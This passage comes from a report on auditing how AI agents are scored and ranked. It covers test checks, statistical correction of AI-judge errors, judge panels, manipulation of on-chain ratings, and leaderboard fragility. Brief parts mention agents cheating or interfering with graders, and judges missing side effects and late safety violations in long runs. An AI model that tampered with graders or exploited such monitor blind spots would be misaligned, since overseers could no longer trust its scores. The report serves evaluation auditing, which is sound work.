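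Whatever the rule, the scorer should publish it before the test and apply it to every agent. The task instructions also have to be clear, because METR believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. An auditor with the records can calculate the scores under each rule to see whether the choice of rule changes an agent's rank.

### Carrying out the check

The auditor can begin with the tests alone, before reading any agent's work:

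1. *Run a known-good solution several times.* It should pass every time. If it always fails, the test or its setup is broken. If it fails only sometimes, the verdict depends partly on chance.
2. *Run another correct solution, from an expert who has not seen the tests.* The benchmark's own solution cannot expose an overly strict test, because the test was made to fit it. If the expert's solution fails, the test probably requires something that the task does not mention.
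3. *Run an empty submission, then one with a known fault.* Both should fail. If the empty one gets any credit, the scoring logic has a gap. If only the faulty one passes, the test checks too little.

The next step is to have experts read random samples of the passes and failures, with the full record of each run. Suppose a test passes 600 of 1,000 submissions, and the experts read 60 passes and 60 failures. They find that six of the passes were undeserved and 12 of the failures were correct work, which suggests 60 wrong passes and 80 wrong failures in the whole set. On those estimates, about 620 submissions were good, and the test passed 540 of them, a sensitivity of 87 per cent. It failed 320 of the 380 bad ones, a specificity of 84 per cent.

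The test's pass rate of 60 per cent is close to the true 62 per cent because false passes and false failures nearly cancel out. But about 140 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the errors for a single agent may all be of one kind. The auditor should therefore break the results down by agent, or at least by groups of similar agents.

The remaining checks use the records of all the runs:

| Fault | How it shows itself | What else could cause it |
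|---|---|---|
| Test rejects correct work | Strong agents fail the same task with different solutions that experts accept | The description is clear and the agents missed a requirement |
| Test passes bad work | Agents pass, but experts find part of the task undone | The experts expect more than the task asks for |
| Agent interfered with the grader | The stored result differs from a rerun of the same work in a clean environment | The test gives different results by chance |
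| Credit without evidence | A positive score with no saved file, no completed action or a timeout | The task needed only a short written answer, or the log is incomplete |
| Leaked task | The agent supplies details that appear nowhere in the task, or does much worse on new tasks | The detail is a common convention, or the new tasks are harder |

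## Checking an AI judge against human labels

Much of the work agents do has no automatic test, so scorers have an AI judge mark it. An auditor cannot read the judge's rules in its code, so must compare its verdicts with reference labels from people who know the work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the judge at Tern's marketplace only passes or fails each job.

### The standard correction

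Experts label a few hundred jobs and find that the judge passes 90 per cent of the good ones and fails 80 per cent of the bad ones. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.8. It passes 55 per cent of the jobs of agent B, but some of those are bad jobs that slipped through, and some of B's good jobs failed. If half of B's jobs are good, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 correctly and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 wrongly, which adds up to the observed 0.55. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula that works backwards from the observed rate in 1978, for medical screening tests:

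true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For B, this is 0.35 / 0.70, or 0.50.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because raw pass rates are biased. With the judge above, an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time gets a pass rate of 34 per cent, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time gets 76 per cent. The errors raise low scores and lower high ones, which matters if a contract depends on a fixed threshold. The correction does not change the ranking if the scorer applies the same formula to every agent, because a higher pass rate then always gives a higher corrected score.

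The formula's denominator is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad work equally often. Because the formula divides by it, an error of 2 points in the pass rate becomes about 3 points if the index is 0.7, and 10 points if it is 0.2. The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labels, however many jobs the judge has marked. They suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad jobs first, then collecting more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

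A scorer would like to use those 200 labels for every agent, including agents that join later. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate when the share of correct work changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether the work is correct.

### How the correction fails

Suppose that agent A succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs, but the runs are long and the judge often fails to follow them. As a result, the judge passes only 60 per cent of A's successful runs.

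| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of good work the judge passes | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Share of bad work the judge passes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Corrected rate, using 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

A is the better agent by 10 points, but the raw pass rates put it 11 points behind, and the correction widens that gap to 16. This is differential error. It can occur without prejudice against A, even if the judge doesn't know whose work it is marking, because a difference in the runs is enough to cause it.

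Ameur and colleagues derive the general size of the mistake. Let *r* be the agent's true success rate, *s* and *c* the sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample, and *s*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>A</sub> the judge's actual values for this agent. With a large sample, the corrected score is off by

[*r* × (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*) + (1 − *r*) × (*c* − *c*<sub>A</sub>)] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For A, this is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.9) / 0.7, or −0.26, which lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.34. Two agents swap ranks when their biases differ by more than their true scores, so close competitors are most at risk.

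The two terms in the formula can also cancel each other out, as an automatic test's wrong passes and wrong failures can. If the judge passed 65 per cent of A's bad work instead of 20 per cent, A's corrected score would be exactly 0.60, even though half the individual verdicts would be wrong.

### How much judges' errors differ between agents

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains more than 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents, which experts labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three of the benchmark's judges. The judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of runs, but only 0.18, 0.36 and 0.48 on the longest third, which included runs that hit a limit. When individual agents' scores were corrected using the judges' error rates on the other agents, the corrected scores were off by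 between −19 and +10 points. The long runs may have differed in other ways, so the analysis does not prove that length caused the drop in sensitivity.

Two of those judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer models on 292 runs from the same benchmark. Given one successful and one failed run chosen at random, GPT-5.6 with reasoning scores the successful one higher about 92 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus about 93 per cent. Every judge was poor at spotting side effects. These averages don't show whether newer judges handle long runs as well as short ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that accuracy held up on runs below 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Some judges also missed a safety violation at the end of a run if many harmless steps came before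 it.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied the effect on deciding whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all run in versions of the same simple harness, and chose 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting any verdicts. For each of 250 problems, three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read the problem description and the agent's code change, but not the tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through.

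For the typical agent, the judges approved 78 to 90 per cent of the code that passed the tests, but also 40 to 66 per cent of the code that failed them. They were especially lenient with strong agents. On the same problems, they approved failed code from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed code from the weaker half. To test whether this was due to chance, Li shuffled the verdicts among agents within each problem, keeping successes and failures separate. If a judge is equally accurate for every agent, the real verdicts should look like the shuffled ones, but they differed for all three judges.

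Each of the three judges assessed all 20 pairs, making 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the tests did not. Some of these improvements may still be real, since the test results also leaned towards the newer version in six of the eight. In one pair, however, the newer version scored 0.4 points lower on the tests, while GPT-5 mini rated it 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol 9.6 points better. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests confirmed. The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, so an auditor who checked only the overall ranking would have missed these disagreements.

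Without correction, the judges' estimates of the change between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Li then measured each judge's error rates on the old version and used them to correct the new version's score. This raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. Most of the harm came from dividing by Youden's index, which was typically only 0.19 to 0.38. Sampling noise accounts for some of the increase. In simulations of a judge with the same error rates for every agent, the correction multiplied the error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. On the part of the data that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

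Li's paper is a single-author preprint. Li keeps the code and individual verdicts private, and discloses using GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, to help with the design, analysis and writing. The paper also treats the benchmark's test results as correct, although OpenAI found some of the tests faulty. Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to review some of the disagreements between the judges and the tests. Its verdict matched the judges' on 23 per cent of the failed code that most judges had accepted, and on 49 per cent of the passing code that most had rejected. Some of the apparent judge errors are therefore probably test errors. GPT-5.5's verdicts did not contradict the failures of strong agents more often than those of weak ones, which suggests that faulty tests don't explain the leniency. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model, and no human had reviewed the cases.

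*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) supports the finding about reused error rates with a comparison of two models on multiple-choice biology questions, where the right answers are known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero in every case, so the wrong rankings looked statistically significant.

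Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. On the biology questions, the two judges' index was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing error rates. There was no such warning on the mathematics questions, yet the corrected gap was 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when the true gap was 0.3. The check can therefore show that error rates should not be shared, but passing it does not prove that sharing them is safe.

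Judges' errors do not always favour the same kind of agent. Judges were more likely to accept a failed run if other agents had solved the task in the web-browsing data, but less likely to in the coding data. An auditor therefore cannot assume the direction of the error and needs human labels for runs by the agents being compared. Li also randomly added the agent's closing message to what the judge read, to test whether it persuaded judges to accept bad code. Acceptance of failed code changed by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

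### Labels and the definition of success

A judge can also disagree with the labels because it applies a different standard. Li's study included τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations and counts an agent as successful if the customer database ends up correct. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. The confidence interval for that difference excluded zero by a wide margin.

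The reason was a rule in the agents' instructions against using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke it about seven times in a typical successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o broke it far less often. The benchmark's scoring didn't take the rule into account, but the judge was told to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. The judge cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

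GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy and wrong only by the benchmark's definition of success. The marketplace therefore has to define a pass before anyone labels a job. If its clients care only about the finished ledger, the experts and the judge should both ignore how Tern produced it.

Experts sometimes disagree with one another. In the part of *AgentRewardBench* that Li used, two experts both labelled 84 web-browsing runs and gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of them. An auditor should have a second expert label some of the jobs and report how often the two agree, because a judge cannot reliably agree with the labels more often than the experts agree with each other.

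### Labelling a random sample

Ameur and colleagues recommend a method that does not rely on the judge's errors being the same for every agent:

1. Have the judge mark every job.
2. Give each job a known chance of human labelling. The chance can differ between jobs but must never be zero.
3. Draw the jobs by lot and have experts label them.
4. Use the labels to predict, for every job, how likely it is to be good, given the judge's verdict and features such as the length of the run. The prediction for a job must not use that job's own label.
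5. For each labelled job, subtract the prediction from the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and divide the result by the job's chance of selection.
6. Add these corrections to the sum of all the predictions, and divide by the number of jobs.

Suppose agent A has done 1,000 jobs, and the auditor has experts label 100 of them, chosen at random. The simplest prediction is the judge's own verdict, and the judge passed 440 jobs. Among the 100 labelled jobs, the experts should find about 24 good jobs that the judge failed and eight bad ones that it passed. Each labelled job stands for ten, so the corrected total is 440 + 240 − 80 = 600, and the score is 0.60. The auditor can make this correction without knowing why the judge failed the 24 good jobs.

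The random draw matters because other sources of labels are one-sided. An operator will appeal when the judge fails good work, but not when it passes bad work. If A's operator appealed every wrong failure and nobody questioned the wrong passes, A's score would rise to 0.68.

The raw verdict is a poor prediction for A, though. A poor prediction does not bias the estimate, but it does make it less precise. With the raw verdict, the standard error is 5.1 points, compared with 4.6 for an auditor who ignored the judge and averaged the 100 labels. Step 4 therefore uses the labels to estimate how likely a job is to be good given the judge's verdict. For A, that probability is 82 per cent if the judge passed the job and 43 per cent if the judge failed it. Using these probabilities as the predictions reduces the standard error to about 4.3 points.

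Ameur and colleagues tested the method on four simulated agents, 250 times over. They gave the standard correction the judge's exact average sensitivity and specificity, so its mistakes came only from applying the averages to every agent:

| | Standard correction | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | Under 0.3 points |
| 95% intervals that contained the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9 to 95.0% |

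The standard correction did not produce the right order of all four agents in any of the 250 simulations.

Ameur and colleagues simulated an attempt to improve the correction by estimating separate error rates for 48 kinds of run, based on length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21 per cent of an agent's work fell into kinds with enough labels to use, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12 per cent of the agents' own work reduced it to about 2 points.

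These results come from partly artificial data, and nobody has yet run the full procedure on real agents with live judges. However, the lack of bias follows from the random draw rather than the simulation, as long as the auditor controls the draw and the experts are right.

If the auditor has no labels for some of an agent's work, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, one kind of work, making up 20 per cent of the total, had no usable labels. The agent's true rate could lie anywhere from 0.445 to 0.645, and was 0.525. Applying the error rates from short runs to all the work gave 0.431, which is outside the range. If two agents' ranges overlap, the scores don't establish which agent is better, and the ranking should show this.

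### The cost of labels

If the marketplace has 2,000 agents that each do ten jobs a month, labelling 12 per cent of the jobs means 2,400 labels each month. At 20 minutes per label, that takes 800 hours of expert time. Labelling 40 jobs for every agent would take more than 26,000 hours.

Even the 800 hours would provide only about one label per agent, which is too little data for the method to work. Suppose again that Tern's ten jobs are marked out of 100, and that each has a one in ten chance of being checked by an expert. If the expert checks the job wrongly marked 62 and raises it to 92, the correction is 30 / 0.1, or 300 marks. Spread over ten jobs, that raises Tern's average from 90.3 to an impossible 120.3. If the expert doesn't check that job, the average stays at 90.3. Over many repetitions the results would average the correct 93.3, but Tern's operator gets only one result. To settle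 a dispute over Tern's contract, an expert has to re-mark all ten jobs.

Random labelling works better for large groups of agents, such as those that have long runs or use one developer's models. For example, the auditor could collect 100 good jobs with short runs and 100 with long runs. If the judge passes 90 of the short runs and 60 of the long runs, the gap is more than five times its standard error. A gap between 90 and 85 would be only about one standard error, so an audit of this size can find a serious fault but not a slight one.

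To compare two versions of an agent, Li recommends drawing tasks at random and labelling both versions' work on each. On the coding data, labels for 80 tasks gave confidence intervals that averaged 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts, weighted by how useful they had proved, reduced this to 14.2 points. The reduction is small because two versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, and only the tasks where they differ show which is better. On the web-browsing data, the interval shrank by 13 per cent. With only 20 tasks, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true difference about one time in ten, so Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

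Small differences between agents may be impossible to detect. Li calculates that if two versions differ on a quarter of tasks, detecting a 5-point gap in their performance on future tasks takes about 780 labelled pairs without an AI judge and 610 with one. Many benchmarks are smaller than that. A scorer can't reliably rank two such agents on 300 tasks, whichever judge it uses. When agents are this close, an AI judge is more useful for choosing which comparisons humans should label than for replacing human labels.

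A scorer could save money by checking its judge against the same labelled examples every month. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it misjudges a new agent's work.

### Panels of judges

Scorers often add judges to make up for a lack of labels. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time. But language models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

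Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *correlation*)

which for ten judges is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better than another only because the calculation had ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put the value of a panel of nine at about 2.2 independent votes and found that it did no better than its best member in any meaningful way.

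Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts provide only as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same instructions.

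Independent errors would not solve the problem of differential error either. Suppose that each of three judges passes good work 90 per cent of the time on short runs and 40 per cent on long ones. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the majority passes 97 per cent of the good short runs and only 35 per cent of the good long ones. Using the panel widens the gap from 50 points to 62.

Panels help when the judges lean in opposite directions. In the customer-service data, three judges favoured Claude and one favoured GPT-4o. The panel's estimate of the gap between the agents on retail tasks was off by 0.5 points when a conversation needed three of the four votes to pass, but 8.3 points too large when it needed two. In the coding data, where all three judges were too lenient with strong agents, a majority vote was off by 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the average single judge. Without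 some human labels, a scorer cannot know whether its judges lean in opposite directions or share a bias, or which voting rule to choose.

In theory, an auditor can estimate the error rates of three AI judges without human labels, from how often the judges agree. This works only if the judges' errors are independent, which the auditor cannot determine from their verdicts alone. When Ameur and colleagues simulated judges that shared more and more of their errors, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With human labels for a random 10 per cent of the work, the average error stayed below 1 point.

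A panel can also change many individual results without changing the average much. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges decide whether 378 player actions in a simulated crisis exercise succeeded, using the same dice rolls each time. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the outcomes that a fixed rule had produced, but the number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out.

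A judge with less freedom was also more consistent. When Epstein ran a single judge again, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed if it could only adjust the rule's result, compared with 14 to 16 per cent if it set the difficulty itself. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and results may differ for marking agents' work rather than refereeing a game. But an auditor can easily run the same check on a marketplace by having the judge or panel mark the same jobs twice and counting how many verdicts change for each agent. Counting by agent matters because the overall pass rate could stay the same while Tern and a rival swap places.

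## Recomputing the ranking

A ranking can be wrong even if every mark behind it is right, because the scorer also decides which marks count and how to combine them. To check this stage, the auditor takes the stored marks as they are and rebuilds the published ranks:

1. Get a copy of the records from the moment the scorer published the ranking. A later copy may contain new ratings or re-marked jobs.
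2. Write a new program from the published formula. The scorer's own code would repeat any mistake the scorer made.
3. Compare every score and rank with the published ones. Where they differ, use replay to find the rule responsible.

Rounding or duplicate records cause many differences. The auditor should still trace all of them, because an unexplained difference may come from a rule that the scorer never published.

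Rules for excluding records need particular attention. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, anyone can audit the ranking because the code is public and the company releases a fraction of its data. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that Arena removes duplicate prompts, suspicious votes and contests with unreleased models before publishing the data. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from the researchers' own record of 197,217 short Arena conversations cut it by about a fifth. A filter that removes that much could change ranks, and only someone with the unfiltered records can recompute the ranking without it.

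### Averaged ratings

The simplest aggregation rule is the mean. The ERC-8004 registry has a built-in function that returns the mean of whichever ratings a user selects by rater and tag. A mean makes sense only if all the ratings use one scale, and Xiong and colleagues found many scales in use:

| Tag | Blockchain | Ratings | Median | Range | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BSC | 5,309 | 70 | 65 to 95 | Score out of 100 |
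| health-check | Ethereum | 13 | 4 | 3 to 4 | Score out of 5 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 4 | 3 to 100 | Some out of 5, some out of 100 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | 1 | 1 | Yes or no |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 1,661.5 | 50 to 4,971 | Amount of money |

An agent with a health check of 4 and revenues of 1,600 would have a meaningless average of 802. Selecting a single tag avoids this problem, except for "review", where some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so the mean of 36.5 describes neither group. Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents registered on several blockchains and found no significant correlation between them.

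The registry's designers left the field open so that it could hold response times or income as well as opinions. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that defines each tag's unit, range and direction (a higher response time, for example, is worse). Without such a list, the auditor has to sort the ratings by tag and apparent scale, average each group separately, and report how many ratings had no clear scale.

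The registry also accepts almost any number, so one rating can move a mean anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, a single new rating moves the mean to a target *t* if its value is

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

If an agent has 20 ratings that average 85, one more rating of 190 raises its mean to 90, while one more of −1,700 lowers it to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and a single added rating of about −155,000 would have brought its mean to zero.

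A scorer can prevent this by limiting ratings to between 0 and 100, but then an attacker can simply add more of them. The number of added 100s that raises the mean to *t* is

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

For the agent with 20 ratings, this is 20 × 5 / 10, or ten ratings. At the median transaction fees in the study, ten ratings would cost about 55 US cents on Ethereum and less than three cents on Base. Lowering a well-rated agent's mean takes even fewer ratings, because the mean is further from the bottom of the scale than from the top. Two ratings of zero would lower this agent's mean from 85 to 77.3.

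Few agents have as many as 20 ratings. For tags that appear to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain needs only one more rating of 100 to reach a score of 90, and 68 to 88 per cent of agents need five or fewer. Inflating a score offered little gain, since the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received only $0.70. A marketplace that awarded contracts based on these scores would increase that gain without making ratings more expensive.

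The median, or middle rating, is harder to move. If all 20 ratings are close to 85, adding ten 100s leaves the median close to 85. To raise it to 100, an attacker needs to add about as many ratings as the honest clients gave. The median is less stable when clients disagree. If ten clients gave 80 and ten gave 90, the median is 85, and a single added 100 raises it to 90.

The median also gives little protection when ratings are scarce. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC, so an attacker could often outnumber the honest clients with a handful of fake ratings. On Base and BSC, the raters flagged as coordinated wrote more than 90 per cent of the ratings, so the median there may mostly reflect their opinion. The median does not solve the problem of mixed scales either, and it can hide rare disasters. An agent that scores 95 on nine jobs and 0 on the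 tenth has the same median as one that scores 95 on all ten.

The auditor can rank the agents by the mean, the median, a trimmed mean that leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of ratings, and a mean that counts each rater only once. Counting each rater once can matter a lot, because one rater on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. If an agent's rank changes with the formula, the scorer should have to justify its choice of formula.

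### Rankings from head-to-head contests

Arena's original ranking comes from votes between two answers. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores. On Arena's scale, the formula is

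chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B's score − A's score)/400</sup>)

An agent rated 20 points above another wins about 53 per cent of their contests. A 100-point lead raises this to 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead to 91 per cent. Two agents next to each other on the leaderboard can therefore be almost equally good.

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded results most likely. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 contests against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The best-fitting scores put A about 70 points above B, and B about 70 above C. They imply that A would beat C 69 per cent of the time, even if the two have never competed.

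The formula leaves some choices to the scorer. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the scorer has to set one score arbitrarily. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed data in which Arena had set the model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114. Changing that number would shift every score without changing the ranking. How the scorer treats ties, however, can change the ranking. Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side, but a scorer could also discard ties, so the auditor should rerun the ranking both ways.

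The prediction for A and C is reliable only if the contests were of the same kind. If A beat B at writing and B beat C at coding, we can't tell from those results how A would do against C at either. Arena's mix of requests changes over time. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation of 2,000 contests among four models while the mix of tasks shifted. When one model left halfway through, its old results stayed in the calculation, and the final order of all four changed. Arena had also removed some kinds of model more than others, retiring or no longer showing 80 per cent of proprietary models, 88 per cent of those whose weights anyone can download and 89 per cent of fully open-source ones.

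The ranking also depends on which agents have met. In another simulation, with seven models of known strength, the ranking was correct when every model could meet every other. When each met only a few opponents, four of the seven were ranked wrongly. The formula gives every agent a definite score only if a chain of wins leads from each agent to every other. An agent that has never lost has no definite score, because a higher score always fits its record better. The auditor can check for these chains with a short program, then compare the predicted and actual win rates for every pair that has met often. Large gaps suggest that a single score cannot describe the agents.

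### How few votes decide the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how easily removing a few votes changes a ranking. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential ones, and recalculates the whole ranking to confirm the result.

Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. One version of GPT-4 had narrowly led another. The second-place version had unexpectedly lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without those two losses it came first.

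Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the test in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026) by also adding votes and reversing existing ones. The table compares the two studies on seven datasets, two of them from sport. Vision Arena ranks models that interpret images, WebDev Arena ranks models that build web pages, and MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions.

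| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader: Huang and colleagues | Removed: Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed: Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
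| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The studies agree on three of the seven sets but differ tenfold on WebDev Arena, so the result depends on details of the analysis, possibly including how it treats ties. An auditor who reports such a number should publish the code that produced it. Both methods can also miss a smaller set of votes that would have been enough.

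Oyarhoseini and colleagues report that changing less than 1 per cent of the data can replace the leader, but their figures show this for four of the seven sets when they removed votes and five when they reversed them. MT-bench required the largest percentage of votes to be changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions may explain this. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

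A lead that depends on two votes is no evidence that the leader is better, because a model that wins half of 4,000 contests could easily have won 30 more or 30 fewer by luck. Such a fragile lead doesn't mean that anyone cheated or that the wrong model came first, and chance would rarely remove exactly those two votes. Rankings based on human votes were not clearly more fragile than those based on an AI judge's verdicts, and professional basketball rankings were about as fragile as the Arena's.

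Confidence intervals help only partly. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted how many changes would put a lower-ranked model ahead of its neighbour by more than the margins of error. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as reversing their order alone. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the Arena votes, the number of removals rose from two to 19.

Withdrawing a whole model can change a ranking more than removing individual votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential of the 64 models in the Arena data, which had 6.2 per cent of the votes, and 28 others changed rank, one by ten places. On MT-bench, removing a model with 30 per cent of the votes changed no other model's rank. An auditor can run the same test by leaving out one agent at a time, which is especially useful if the scorer lets operators withdraw their agents.

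### Picking the best of several attempts

A ranking can also mislead when some results go unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which draws on about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names, and publish only the one they chose. The paper counted 27 such variants from Meta in the period leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models in 2025, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for images. It found ten from Google and none from university laboratories.

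The researchers identified each anonymous model's owner by asking the model who had made it, so some attributions may be wrong. They also collected the data just before Meta's release, so Meta's count may not be typical.

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points, or a margin of about 20 points either way. The margins in the researchers' test with two identical copies were similar. By chance, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen variant's score will be about 15 points too high. The excess is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

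Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten measured scores is about 22 points above the variants' true average, with half of the difference due to quality and half to luck. The researchers submitted two different versions of their Aya-Vision-32B model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear how much of the gap was real.

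The paper's simulation leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. The gain depends on how much the variants differ, and outsiders cannot know how much Meta's 27 variants differed.

Developers also collect data through private variants. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. This data is valuable because prompts recur. In the researchers' sample, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

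To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training data coming from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, and the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data improved their answers to Arena's prompts but not their general knowledge. An AI judge replaced Arena's voters, so the win rates may reflect the weaknesses of such judges. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not that any company trained its models this way.

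Arena disputed much of this. In a statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, it said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, to prevent developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". According to The Decoder, Arena also denied that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage, and said it tried to meet every developer's request for testing. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the number of contests is unequal because it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience, and that large laboratories often have several of the best models.

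Willison objected that the reply skipped the main point, because a developer could still test dozens of models and release only the winner. Whether luck inflates the published score depends on which votes Arena counts. If it counted only votes cast after the developer chose the winner, the 15 points of luck would disappear on average. If it also counted the test votes, the luck would fade as new votes came in, and the score would be about 1.5 points too high once there were nine times as many new votes as test votes. In both cases, the developer would still benefit from knowing which variant Arena's voters prefer, while a rival with one submission would have to guess.

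The researchers asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants, including withdrawn ones, and to limit how many each developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena told them it was reviewing some of their recommendations, such as a fairer way of choosing which models to show. In its September 2025 policy, Arena promises to log every change of method in a public changelog and to list only generally available models. Variants that are never released therefore still don't appear on the leaderboard.

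Tern's marketplace has the same weakness if it lets one operator enter several agents. Suppose a rival's agent has a true average score of 88, and its monthly score varies by chance with a standard error of 2 points. One copy has a 16 per cent chance of reaching 90 in a given month. If the operator enters ten copies under different names, the chance that at least one reaches 90 is 82 per cent, even if every mark is correct. The auditor should therefore ask for every agent each operator has entered, including withdrawn ones, and recompute the winner's score from jobs it did after the operator chose it.

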